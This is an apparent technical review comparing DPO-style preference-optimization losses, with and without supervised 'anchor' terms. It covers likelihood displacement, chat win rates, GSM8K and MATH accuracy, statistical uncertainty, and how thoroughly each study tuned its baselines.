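With $\mu$ at 0.5, the inner logarithm can't fall below −0.693, however improbable the rejected response becomes. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, lowering the rejected response's probability can therefore reduce the loss only from 0.693 to 0.659. Under DPO, a rejected log-ratio of −10 would by itself reduce the loss to 0.313. Any further reduction under Bounded-DPO has to come from raising the chosen response's probability, and the loss reaches its minimum only when that probability is one.

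Bounded-DPO gives the rejected response half the weight of the chosen one at the start and about an eighth once the rejected response's log-ratio reaches −2, which is only a slight drop per token in text of ordinary length. Training should therefore soon come close to supervised training on the chosen responses, with a weight that shrinks as they become more probable. This weighting acts as an anchor, although it isn't an added term.

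### Chat win rates

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared all three anchors with DPO on AlpacaEval 2. They started from a Llama-3-8B model with supervised chat training and used GPT-4.1 as the judge to save money. (Lead author Jinlong Pang is a different person from Richard Pang, whose group proposed the averaged supervised term for reasoning.)

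Im, Danieli and colleagues (*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, 2026) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO, SimPO, DPO+NLL and DPO-Positive. Two had already been through their developers' full instruction tuning. Each cell in the table gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw win rate. The Llama-3-8B column comes from Pang, Zhu and colleagues, and the others come from Im and colleagues.

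| Loss | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.73 / 10.19 | 18.17 / 14.54 | 18.84 / 25.09 | 4.50 / 2.92 |
| DPO | 9.37 / 16.77 | 23.66 / 18.13 | 21.72 / 24.18 | 8.96 / 8.12 |
| SimPO | 6.77 / 14.04 | 26.34 / 19.68 | 26.74 / 28.68 | 5.15 / 3.66 |
| DPO+NLL | 4.25 / 8.45 | 20.11 / 18.32 | 4.12 / 4.07 | 2.69 / 3.70 |
| DPO-Positive | 4.53 / 4.04 | 18.22 / 14.76 | 15.92 / 20.73 | 4.42 / 3.86 |
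| Cal-DPO | 4.56 / 7.45 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Every anchored model scores below both DPO and SimPO on the length-controlled measure. The same is mostly true of raw win rates, but DPO+NLL matches DPO on Mistral, and both anchors match SimPO on OLMo, where SimPO barely improves on the starting model. DPO and SimPO each lead the other on two of the four starting models.

Sampling error can't explain the gaps between DPO and the anchored variants on Llama-3-8B. DPO's raw win rate corresponds to 135 wins in 805 comparisons, against 68 for DPO+NLL, 60 for Cal-DPO and between 32 and 33 for DPO-Positive, counting ties as half. The smallest gap is about five standard errors. By this judge, preference training with an anchor brought almost no improvement. All three anchored models have lower raw win rates than the model they started from, and their length-controlled rates are less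 than a point higher.

DPO-Positive often barely changes the starting model's length-controlled win rate. The difference is within a tenth of a point on Mistral and OLMo, and within a point on Llama-3-8B. This may be because the penalty kept these models close to the reference model, which would fit the small changes in DPO-Positive's likelihood curves from Cho and colleagues.

One of the most striking results in the table, DPO+NLL's length-controlled win rate of 4.12 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is also the least trustworthy. The model scored 18.84 before training. The main results from Im and colleagues also include the older AlpacaEval 1, which they used to select settings. DPO+NLL scores 76.43 on it in the main results but 93.52 in an appendix table, higher than any other method on this model. The two figures can hardly come from the same run. If the better run exists, its AlpacaEval 2 score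 isn't reported.

Their figures for their own method also vary. Each of the three models has the same AlpacaEval 1 score in the main results and the appendix, which suggests that the models are the same too, but the AlpacaEval 2 scores differ by about two to four points. They report standard errors of about half a point or less for the length-controlled rates. Gaps of a few points in these three columns are therefore weaker evidence than the standard errors suggest.

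### The methods these studies proposed

Pang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the difficulty lies in pairs of similar-quality responses. Their method, MixDPO, sorts pairs by the difference between the dataset judge's ratings of the two responses. It applies DPO to the pairs with a clear difference, then switches to supervised training on the chosen responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs, whose ratings differ by less than 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, MixDPO achieves a length-controlled win rate of 14.42 and a raw win rate of 36.65, both far above DPO's.

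They also tried discarding pairs using CHES, a score proposed by Razin and colleagues that identifies pairs likely to cause displacement because the model represents the two responses similarly. Training on the safest 90% of pairs gave 8.13 and 13.91, and training on the safest 50% gave 6.16 and 11.93. Both subsets gave better results than any of the three anchors but worse results than DPO on all the data.

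MixDPO's lead isn't very stable. When the supervised stage received the second-hardest tenth of the pairs instead of the hardest, the length-controlled rate dropped to 8.72, slightly below DPO's, though the raw rate stayed at 30.31. The length-controlled rate was 7.05 when difficulty was measured with a reward model and 8.75 when it was measured by the distance between the two responses' embeddings. On Arena-Hard, MixDPO scored 16.6 on Llama-3-8B, while DPO scored 20.4 and SimPO 20.2. On MT-Bench, MixDPO scored 6.17, ahead of DPO at 5.94 and SimPO at 6.09.

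Im and colleagues propose a different kind of anchor, which acts on the pair as a whole. Let $\bar\pi(y \mid x)$ be the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities. They add the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)^2$$

which grows when the combined value for the two responses moves in either direction. If training lowers the rejected response, the penalty is smallest when the chosen one rises by enough to compensate. A supervised term, in contrast, keeps raising the chosen response without any such limit.

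Their version of DPO also divides log-probabilities by length. Its length-controlled win rate was higher than plain DPO's by 1.8 points on Mistral, 3.3 on Llama-3.1 and 0.9 on OLMo. They also trained the length-normalized loss without the penalty, and found that adding the penalty raised the win rate by 1.9, 0.9 and 0.7 points, respectively. Most of the improvement over DPO on Llama-3.1 may therefore come from length normalization.

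They also added the penalty to SimPO, in a rare test of an anchored SimPO. The penalty lowered the length-controlled win rate by 0.3 points on Mistral and 1.2 on Llama-3.1, but raised it by 3.6 on OLMo. SimPO had worked poorly on OLMo without the penalty, and adding it lowered OLMo's scores on tests of knowledge and common sense.

### What training did to the probabilities

Direct measurements suggest that the anchors do keep the likelihood of the chosen responses from falling, which makes the chat results harder to explain.

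Cho and colleagues built a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses to each. They trained a small, randomly initialized network on one preference pair per prompt, so two responses to each prompt appeared in no pair. With DPO and DPO-Positive, some of these unseen responses kept or gained probability. DPO-Positive stopped the chosen response's probability from falling, but on one prompt that probability barely changed. DPO+NLL and Bounded-DPO moved probability to the chosen response as intended. The task favours losses like these because its ideal outcome is to give the chosen response a probability of one, which is a poor goal for a chat model, since many answers to a question can be good.

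The 100-pass likelihood curves come from a harsher setting than the IFEval results. The 0.5B model was trained on only 1% of UltraFeedback, roughly 640 pairs, at a learning rate 50 to 100 times higher than in the main experiment. Under DPO, the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability, so other text gained it. Bounded-DPO and the two anchored losses raised the probability of the chosen response and lowered that of the rejected one.

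Cho and colleagues also measured the KL divergence from the reference model, which indicates how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. It reached 372 for DPO, 347 for DPO+NLL, 240 for DPO-Positive and 177 for Bounded-DPO. The supervised term in DPO+NLL prevented displacement but let the model drift almost as far as DPO did, in another direction. As an example, they asked each model for $X$ when $X^2+3=12$. The DPO model kept repeating the same line, and the DPO+NLL model produced a long string of meaningless fractions. The DPO-Positive model wrote a coherent but wrong solution. Only the Bounded-DPO model arrived at 3 and −3, after some muddled algebra. This is a single prompt, and hardly anyone trains a model this way, so the example mainly shows what heavy overfitting does under each loss.

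Mouiche and Bahi (2026) report the final figures for Cal-DPO that the original Cal-DPO paper left out, in *Gradient-Gated DPO*. They trained Pythia-410M on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. The values below are changes in log-probability from the starting model, averaged over held-out data. The gap is the preference margin before multiplication by $\beta$.

| Loss | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Unrelated responses |
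|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −26.35 | 14.45 | −27.55 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −9.43 | 8.48 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −6.74 | 7.77 | −3.02 |

Cal-DPO reversed the fall in the chosen responses' likelihood and ended with about half of DPO's gap. IPO has no anchor, but it pulls the gap toward a fixed size, as one part of Cal-DPO's calibration term does, and it removed most of the displacement. Limiting the gap may therefore contribute more to Cal-DPO's result than the anchor does. However, the two losses aim at gaps of different sizes for the same $\beta$, so the comparison doesn't isolate the anchor's effect.

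The amount of displacement also varies widely between models. In the same study, DPO lowered the chosen log-probability of LLaMA-7B by only 0.06 on the dialogue data and raised it by 1.13 on UltraFeedback, so an anchor had little to correct. Mouiche and Bahi ran no standard benchmarks. Their only test of answer quality uses 30 prompts and compares losses with and without their modification, so it doesn't show how Cal-DPO compares with DPO.

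An anchor can keep the chosen responses' likelihood from falling and still weaken the preference signal. Im and colleagues measured how often the trained models' implicit rewards, divided by length, ranked held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly. Across the three models, DPO scored 71 to 81%, SimPO 60 to 82% and DPO-Positive 62 to 73%. DPO+NLL scored 53% on Mistral, 38% on Llama-3.1 and 59% on OLMo. A model would be expected to score near 50% if it had learned to produce this kind of text but not which of two responses is better.

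### How far the anchored baselines were tuned

None of the three studies reports tuning the anchors as carefully as its own method.

Pang, Zhu and colleagues write that they "directly applied" the Cal-DPO loss and implemented DPO+NLL. They give no supervised weight, penalty weight, $\beta$ or learning rate for any of the anchored runs, and do not indicate that they searched for good values. For MixDPO, they tried several learning rates, three rating thresholds and three measures of difficulty, and compared the results on AlpacaEval 2 itself. Their DPO and SimPO baselines for Llama-3-8B are models that Meng and colleagues had already tuned and released.

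Their own training code seems to have worked, because a general fault would also have affected the run on the safest 90% of pairs. That run, presumably with the ordinary DPO loss, came within about three points of the released DPO model on the raw win rate and closer on the length-controlled one. A fault specific to one loss is still possible, and at least one other baseline in the paper looks broken. SelectiveDPO, which discards difficult pairs, scored 3.25 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 19.53 for DPO.

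For DPO and SimPO, Im and colleagues list the three values of $\beta$ and three learning rates they searched for each model, plus five values of $\gamma$ for SimPO. They list no values of $\beta$ or of the anchor's weight for DPO+NLL and DPO-Positive. They note that DPO-Positive "uses the best setting for each model", so some search took place, but they don't say how wide it was.

Cho and colleagues describe their tuning more clearly. They fixed $\alpha$ at 1, DPO-Positive's $\lambda$ at 5, and $\beta$ at 0.1 for every loss. For each loss, they chose the better of two learning rates and the best number of passes over the data. For Bounded-DPO they also tried several mixture shares and found that equal shares did best on IFEval and a mathematics benchmark, the same two benchmarks they used to compare the losses. They did not tune the anchored losses' $\alpha$ or $\lambda$ in this way, which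 makes Bounded-DPO's lead of one or two points harder to interpret.

### Possible causes of the disagreement

The studies contradict each other less than they appear to, because the IFEval gains for DPO+NLL and DPO-Positive are within the noise, while the drops on AlpacaEval 2 are mostly well outside it. Both sets of results are consistent with anchors making little difference to instruction following and hurting chat scores. This doesn't explain why the same kind of training loss does no visible harm in one setting and a lot in the other. No experiment separates the candidate causes, so the explanations below are conjecture, though some have more support than others.

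**The benchmark** is a plausible cause because AlpacaEval 2, unlike IFEval, depends on a judge's preferences. None of these studies scored the same anchored models on both, but Im and colleagues scored theirs on seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. The table shows the average change from the starting model, in percentage points.

| Loss | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
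|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −2.80 | −3.25 | −1.58 |
| SimPO | −3.27 | +1.14 | −0.73 |
| DPO+NLL | +3.88 | +0.53 | −4.89 |
| DPO-Positive | +0.81 | +1.38 | +1.28 |

The anchored losses beat DPO here in five of six cases but lost to it on chat in all six. If each row describes the same model on both kinds of test, the kind of test alone can reverse the ranking. The results for MMLU, one of the seven tests, need caution because the reported standard errors are 0.41 in the DPO rows and about 0.29 in the anchored ones, as if the anchored models had answered about twice as many questions. Leaving out MMLU doesn't change the order of DPO and the two anchors on any of the models.

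Two other losses with a supervised term, ORPO and CPO, show a similar pattern. ORPO, which combines supervised training with a comparison of odds, scored slightly above DPO on IFEval in the 0.5B experiment. On AlpacaEval 2, however, the ORPO version of Llama-3-8B had a length-controlled win rate of 5.43, against 9.37 for DPO. CPO scored 4.25 there, the same as DPO+NLL. The ORPO and CPO models came from Meng and colleagues, so careless training by Pang, Zhu and colleagues can't explain their low scores. A supervised term doesn't always help on academic tests, though. On six such tests in the same paper, CPO averaged 61.5 and DPO 62.1.

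**The anchor's weight** relative to DPO depends on $\beta$ and could matter just as much. On a 200-token response, an averaged supervised term with an $\alpha$ of 1 starts at a tenth of DPO's weight when $\beta$ is 0.1, and at equal weight when $\beta$ is 0.01. Cho and colleagues used 0.1. Pang, Zhu and colleagues used 0.01 for MixDPO and for the DPO models they trained themselves. If they also used 0.01 for DPO+NLL and took $\alpha$ from the original paper, their anchor was about ten times stronger relative to the preference signal than it would be with the same $\alpha$ at a $\beta$ of 0.1. But if Cho and colleagues summed their term over tokens, as their formula does, their anchor was the stronger one.

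MixDPO's results at different thresholds give indirect evidence that too much supervised training hurts performance on this benchmark. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 increased the number of pairs in the supervised stage from 7,387 to 18,653, and the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.42 to 6.48. With 30,653 pairs, half the dataset, it fell to 3.80, and the raw rate fell from 36.65 to 2.61. Supervised training on every chosen response, with no preference loss, lowered the same starting model's length-controlled win rate to 0.27. These experiments vary how many pairs get supervised training and how many are left for DPO, which is only analogous to varying the weight of a term added to DPO.

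Yuan and colleagues trained DPO with a supervised term at five weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and got the best AlpacaEval 2 result at 0.03. Their formula sums this term over tokens, but they also say that at a weight of 0.5 it was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. The DPO loss starts at 0.69, so this is plausible only if the term is averaged over tokens. If it is, the best weight was about a thirtieth of the $\alpha$ of 1 common in work on reasoning. An anchor left at that usual setting could therefore do much worse on chat than a tuned one.

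**Model size** explains little of the difference in results. DPO+NLL did slightly better than DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and much worse on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model family could still matter, because displacement varies a lot between models.

**The learning rate** can't be ruled out as an explanation. The IFEval models were trained at 0.0000005 or 0.000001, and MixDPO did best on Llama-3-8B at 0.000001, so the known settings overlap. But an anchor adds to the push to raise the chosen response's likelihood, so the rate that suits DPO may not suit DPO plus an anchor. Pang, Zhu and colleagues compared five learning rates for each of four methods on a smaller preference dataset, but none of the methods used an anchored loss.

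The starting models also differed in their training data. The Qwen models had already been trained on UltraFeedback's chosen responses, so a supervised term repeated that training. The Llama-3-8B model had been trained on another chat dataset, and Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on their developers' own data. For those three models, a term that raises the likelihood of UltraFeedback's chosen responses also pulls them toward a different, possibly worse, style of answer.

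## Effects on mathematical reasoning accuracy

The best evidence for the supervised term comes from mathematics, where it beat DPO by a wide margin, although anchored losses mostly do worse than DPO when a language model judges chat answers. Researchers measure the effect on mathematics in two ways. Some train on pairs of right and wrong solutions and test whether the model solves more problems. Others train on general chat preferences and then run GSM8K to see whether the model has lost any ability. An anchor could improve results in the first kind of experiment without making any difference in the second.

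### The original experiment with the supervised term

Pang and colleagues started with the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 and used it to generate 30 solutions to each GSM8K training problem. They built ten pairs per problem, each with one right and one wrong solution, and dropped the problems with no wrong solution. This left 55,000 to 60,000 pairs. Nobody checked the reasoning steps, so a chosen solution could contain faulty reasoning and still reach the right number.

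Training ran for at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs each. The researchers held out 1,000 training problems to choose the stopping point, then trained again with those problems included. For comparison, they ran plain DPO on the same pairs, starting once from the chat model and once from a copy already given supervised training on the chosen solutions.

They ran similar experiments on ARC-Challenge, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, and MATH, which consists of competition problems much harder than those in GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of test problems each model answered correctly.

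| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| Supervised training on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO+NLL, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO+NLL, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

On GSM8K, one round with the supervised term (DPO+NLL) scored 11.3 points above plain DPO from the same starting model. If we treat the 1,319 test problems as a random sample, each score has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.3 points. The difference between two independent scores then has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the gap is about six standard errors. On MATH, which has 5,000 test problems, the 5.3-point gap is about seven standard errors. The gain on ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 questions, is much less certain, because DPO+NLL leads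 the better of the two DPO models by 1.3 points, less than one standard error.

The row for supervised training shows that the contribution of each half of the loss varied by task. On MATH, supervised training on the chosen solutions alone reached 16.8%. The combined loss scored only 0.9 points higher, a little over one standard error, and plain DPO did not improve on the starting model. On ARC-Challenge, DPO alone gave most of the improvement, while supervised training alone gave only two points. GSM8K is the only task where the combined loss clearly beat both of its parts.

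Supervised training may score low on ARC-Challenge partly because a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. Some of the chosen explanations therefore reach the right answer by luck despite bad reasoning, and a model gains little by imitating them. Pang and colleagues mention this noise as a risk for their method but don't use it to explain the low score.

The paper's most prominent result, a rise from 55.6% to 81.6% on GSM8K over four rounds, doesn't isolate the anchor's effect because plain DPO was trained for only one round. The extra rounds clearly contributed to the rise. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised DPO+NLL's score from 73.1% to 74.8%, while adding a second round with solutions from the updated model raised it to 78.0%. Gains then shrank, with scores of 81.1% after the third round and 81.6% after the fourth.

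The comparison within the first round also has a weakness. Pang and colleagues tried four values of the supervised weight $\alpha$ and four of $\beta$, but they report no separate search for plain DPO. Only a very poor setting would lower accuracy by 11 points. Still, plain DPO scored below supervised training on GSM8K and no better than the untrained model on MATH, which would normally be a reason to look for better settings.

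The likelihood curves are consistent with displacement on GSM8K, but less so elsewhere. On GSM8K, plain DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions, especially after supervised training, while DPO+NLL raised it. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions kept growing in every case. On ARC-Challenge and MATH, plain DPO barely raised the log-probabilities of the chosen solutions, while DPO+NLL raised them noticeably. Plain DPO can therefore fail to improve mathematical reasoning even when it doesn't make the chosen solutions much less likely.

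Supervised training alone raised the log-probabilities of the rejected solutions almost as much as those of the chosen ones, although the rejected solutions were not in its training data. This is an example of the cross-effect between two responses in a real model. The same model had written both solutions, so learning to write one also made the other more likely. Pang and colleagues suggest that this is why supervised training performed worse than DPO+NLL, which raised the log-probabilities of the chosen solutions and lowered those of the rejected ones.

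The anchor's large effect remains puzzling because the anchor is so weak. With $\alpha$ at 1 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the supervised term starts with a tenth of DPO's weight on a 200-token solution. Part of the explanation may be how DPO treats text that the chosen and rejected solutions share.

### Solutions that share most of their text

*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) proposed DPO-Positive for preference pairs in which the two responses differ by only a few tokens. Such pairs are common in mathematics, because a single wrong digit can make a solution wrong. For example, one GSM8K problem asks how many clips Natalia sold in two months if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The chosen and rejected solutions might be identical except that the chosen one gives 24 for May and the rejected one gives 26.

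The text before the wrong number adds the same amount to both log-ratios, so it cancels out when the DPO loss subtracts one from the other.

Both solutions have the same text before the number, so the model computes the same scores for the next token in each. It turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax, which makes the difference between the log-probabilities of "24" and "26" equal to the difference between their scores. DPO raises the score of "24" and lowers the score of "26" by the same amount, so the chosen solution's number becomes more probable.

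The trouble comes afterwards, where the words are the same again but follow different numbers. Let $p_w(v)$ be the probability of the next shared token $v$ after the chosen text and $p_l(v)$ its probability after the rejected text. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability. The chosen solution pushes the score up and the rejected solution pushes it down, which leaves a net push of

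$$\big(1 - p_w(v)\big) - \big(1 - p_l(v)\big) = p_l(v) - p_w(v)$$

The two contexts differ by one number, so the network represents them almost identically and both pushes act on nearly the same parameters. A sensible continuation is usually more probable after correct text than after an error. When it is, the net push is negative, and DPO makes the continuation less probable in both solutions.

Suppose, for example, that the model gives "24" a probability of 0.90 and "26" a probability of 0.05. Each later token has a probability of 0.95 in the chosen solution and 0.80 in the rejected one, with a single alternative token taking the rest. We ignore interactions between positions and measure changes in log-probability per unit of step size. The chosen solution gains 0.15 at the number and loses 0.015 at each later token, so ten later tokens cancel the gain. With 20 later tokens, the chosen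 solution loses 0.15 in total and the rejected one loses 3.05, so the preference margin grows as intended, but the correct solution becomes less probable.

An anchor changes how the loss affects an opening that both responses share. For any of these losses, the net push on that opening is the weight on raising the chosen response minus the weight on lowering the rejected one, $W_w - W_l$. Under DPO this is always zero. Adding an averaged supervised term makes it $\alpha/|y_w|$, or 0.005 for a 200-token response with an $\alpha$ of 1. This push is tiny, but nothing in the DPO loss opposes it. If solutions by the same model tend to begin alike, a weak anchor would influence them more than its share of the total weight suggests. This is a conjecture, since Pang and colleagues don't report how much text their pairs had in common.

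DPO-Positive gives no push on a shared opening until the chosen response falls below its reference probability. The push is then strong, at 0.275 for the pair with log-ratios of −2 and −10 when $\lambda$ is 5. Cal-DPO's push is $-2(r_w + r_l)$, which is 24 for the same pair and doesn't depend on $\beta$. It is positive whenever the log-ratios sum to less than zero. SimPO's push depends on length. If the chosen response is longer, the downward push on the opening is larger than the upward one, so SimPO makes the shared text less probable.

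Two responses can earn the same rating and share almost no text. Pang, Zhu and colleagues blame displacement on difficult pairs, citing Pal and colleagues among others, but they measure difficulty by the gap between the two ratings. In UltraFeedback, the texts of closely rated pairs even tended to be further apart when measured with an embedding model. Pang, Zhu and colleagues call this result counterintuitive and suspect the embedding model. If the measurement is right, the argument about shared text applies better to pairs of mathematical solutions than to the pairs they call difficult.

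### A retest on ready-made solutions

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for newcomers, still recommends adding the supervised term to DPO when training on reasoning, and gives the setting for Hugging Face's library that weights both losses at 1. It explains that DPO teaches a model to tell good solutions from bad ones but not necessarily to write good ones, partly because the chosen solution may be very different from anything the model would produce.

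That explanation doesn't fit the experiment it is meant to explain. Most of the chosen solutions came from the model itself, so the model already gave them a reasonable probability. Pang and colleagues point this out in their appendix and add that they don't know whether the supervised term is necessary when the training text comes from other sources, such as other models. The guide's reasoning therefore supports using the term on text from other sources, for which its proponents had no results.

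Cho and colleagues later tested something close to that case. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on UltraInteract, an existing set of 220,000 preference pairs for reasoning, so the solutions did not come from the model being trained. They first trained the model on the chosen responses with supervised learning, then made a single pass through the pairs with each loss. They tested on GSM8K with four worked examples in the prompt.

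| Loss | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Problems solved out of 1,319 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.45 | 362 |
| DPO-Positive | 29.04 | 383 |
| DPO+NLL | 26.91 | 355 |
| Bounded-DPO | 29.95 | 395 |

The counts are calculated from the percentages. At this level of accuracy, the standard error is 1.2 points for each score and about 1.7 points for the difference between two independent scores. Compared with DPO, DPO+NLL scores 0.5 points lower, DPO-Positive 1.6 points higher and Bounded-DPO 2.5 points higher. All three differences are smaller than two standard errors.

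As with IFEval, the differences are more reliable than this calculation suggests because the models fail on some of the same problems. The uncertainty in each difference depends on how many problems only one of the two models solves. Bounded-DPO's lead of 33 problems over DPO would reach two standard errors if there were no more than about 270 such problems among the 1,319. DPO-Positive's lead of 21 would require about 110 or fewer. Cho and colleagues don't report these counts.

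Bounded-DPO scored above DPO on GSM8K at every mixture share tested. This result is therefore less likely to depend on chance in a single Bounded-DPO run, but every version was compared with the same DPO run, so chance in that run could affect all the comparisons. The paper also reports no GSM8K score for the model before preference training, so we can't tell whether the four losses improved or reduced its accuracy.

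The retest can't rank the losses, but it limits how much the supervised term could have helped. The range within two standard errors of DPO+NLL's result runs from about 4 points below DPO to 3 points above it. This range doesn't include variation between training runs, but an 11-point gain like the one on Llama 2 would probably still have shown up.

It is hard to say why the gain disappeared, because the two experiments differ in many ways. The original model had 140 times as many parameters. It trained on GSM8K's own training problems, so the supervised term, which rewards imitation, trained it on solutions to problems much like those in the test. Its preference pairs also came from its own output. The supervised term may also have a different form, since Cho and colleagues write theirs as a sum over tokens.

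Cho and colleagues gave their model supervised training on the chosen responses before applying any preference loss, but this probably doesn't explain why their results differ from those of Pang and colleagues. Pang and colleagues found that training in the same order on GSM8K didn't make the supervised term redundant. DPO+NLL scored 73.1% with or without the earlier supervised stage, while plain DPO stayed near 60%.

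### GSM8K after training on chat preferences

Developers who train a model on chat preferences often check that it keeps its other abilities, and GSM8K is a common test. These preference pairs aren't meant to teach mathematics, so changes in the score are side effects.

Yuan and colleagues ran this check on four starting models after training them on UltraFeedback with DPO, SimPO and their own method. Pang, Zhu and colleagues ran it on two starting models with more losses, including CPO, which has a supervised term, and their own MixDPO. They also included KTO, which has no supervised term and learns from individual responses marked as good or bad. The table covers the two starting models that both studies used, which had already been through supervised chat training.

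| Loss | Llama-3-8B, Yuan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, Pang, Zhu and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Yuan and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Pang, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.3 | 47.5 | 34.6 | 38.5 |
| DPO | 54.7 | 52.5 | 31.5 | 30.5 |
| SimPO | 50.4 | 51.5 | 35.0 | 35.5 |
| CPO | not tested | 54.5 | not tested | 35.5 |
| KTO | not tested | 55.5 | not tested | 39.0 |
| MixDPO | not tested | 54.0 | not tested | 38.5 |

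All 14 GSM8K scores from Pang, Zhu and colleagues, including two for SelectiveDPO, are exact multiples of 0.5, even though the paper reports them to two decimal places. The full test set of 1,319 problems could hardly produce this pattern. A score of 47.50%, for example, is impossible, because 626 correct answers give 47.46% and 627 give 47.54%. Only one of the 14 scores, KTO's 55.50% on Llama-3, matches a whole number of correct answers. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, because their scores on the other tests show no such pattern.

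A subset of 200 problems would explain all 14 scores, since each problem would then be worth half a point. No smaller subset would explain them, and with 400 problems, about half the scores should have ended in .25 or .75. Pang, Zhu and colleagues don't mention a subset, so this is an inference from the scores, but other explanations seem unlikely.

With 200 problems, the standard error is about 3.5 points for a single score and about 5 points for the difference between two models. CPO leads DPO by two points (four problems) on Llama-3 and five points (ten problems) on Mistral. Across both starting models, CPO gave 180 correct answers out of 400 and DPO gave 166, a difference of one standard error. KTO scored higher than CPO on both models, so even if CPO's lead over DPO is real, the supervised term may not be the reason for it.

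MixDPO, which also includes some supervised training, beat DPO by 1.5 points on Llama-3 and by 8 points on Mistral. The Mistral gap is about 1.7 standard errors, and MixDPO only matched its starting model there.

Plain DPO raised the GSM8K score on Llama-3 and lowered it on Mistral in both studies. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because both studies used models that Meng and colleagues had released, so Pang, Zhu and colleagues may have retested some of the same models on fewer problems. The scores for the starting models, DPO and SimPO differ between the studies by at most 3.9 points, which is about the difference one would expect with a 200-problem subset.

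DPO and SimPO both reduced accuracy on the two models that their developers had already instruction-tuned. Mistral-7B-Instruct fell from 44.1% to 41.6% with DPO and 39.8% with SimPO, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.8% to 73.5% and 71.3%. On the other two starting models, DPO scored 4.3 points higher than SimPO with Llama-3 and 3.5 points lower with Mistral. If Yuan and colleagues used the full test set, the standard error of a difference between two of their scores is just under two points, so each of these gaps is about two standard errors. Averaged over all four starting models, accuracy fell by 0.6 points with DPO and 1.8 with SimPO.

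Yuan and colleagues' own method, HyPO, which treats the reference model as neutral on pairs it ranks incorrectly, did worse on this test, lowering all four models' scores by 2.9 points on average. They nevertheless conclude that HyPO maintains or improves performance on every task relative to the baselines. Its average over six tests is the highest for three of the four starting models, but that average includes gains on other tests, such as ARC-Challenge, that offset the losses in mathematics.

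This evidence is almost entirely missing for the anchored losses themselves. Yuan and colleagues trained DPO with a supervised term but tested it only on chat. Pang, Zhu and colleagues trained DPO+NLL, DPO-Positive and Cal-DPO on UltraFeedback, but their GSM8K results include none of the three. CPO is the closest substitute, but it also drops the reference model, so its score can't isolate the effect of the supervised term.

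Better measurements would take little extra work. If two models each solve about half the problems, a two-point difference between them reaches two standard errors only with about 5,000 problems, nearly four times the size of GSM8K's test set. MATH has that many, but of the four studies, only Pang and colleagues used it. Counting the problems on which two models disagree would also help, and it requires no further training if the models' answers were saved.

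## Learning to imitate chosen answers written by other models

In the mathematics experiment where the supervised term helped most, the model being trained had written most of the chosen solutions itself. On UltraFeedback, where the chosen responses come from other models, anchored models usually lose to DPO on chat. One explanation is that a supervised term makes a model write more like the models that wrote the chosen responses, which helps only if their answers are better than its own. This is probably right in part, but the experiments support it less clearly than one might expect.

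### What each anchor pulls toward

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of chosen responses to a prompt $x$. Averaged over the data, a supervised term summed over tokens equals

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ doesn't depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero only when the model's distribution equals $q$. The term on its own is therefore lowest when the model perfectly imitates the chosen text, regardless of its quality. Averaging each response's loss over its tokens shifts the target toward shorter text. If chosen responses of 100 and 400 tokens are equally common, the target becomes 80% short responses and 20% long ones.

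*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu et al., 2024) gives an example in which imitation makes the model worse. The chosen responses score 8 out of 10, the rejected ones 6, and the model's own answers 9. Moving the model's distribution a tenth of the way toward the chosen text would lower its average score from 9 to 8.9. In general, moving a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way changes the average by $\varepsilon$ times the difference in quality between the chosen text and the model's own. The rejected responses don't affect this calculation, but they matter to DPO, which might learn what makes an answer better by contrasting them with the chosen responses, and apply that to answers that already score 9.

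Such cases may be common. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimate that about 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen responses come from models that rank below Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers.

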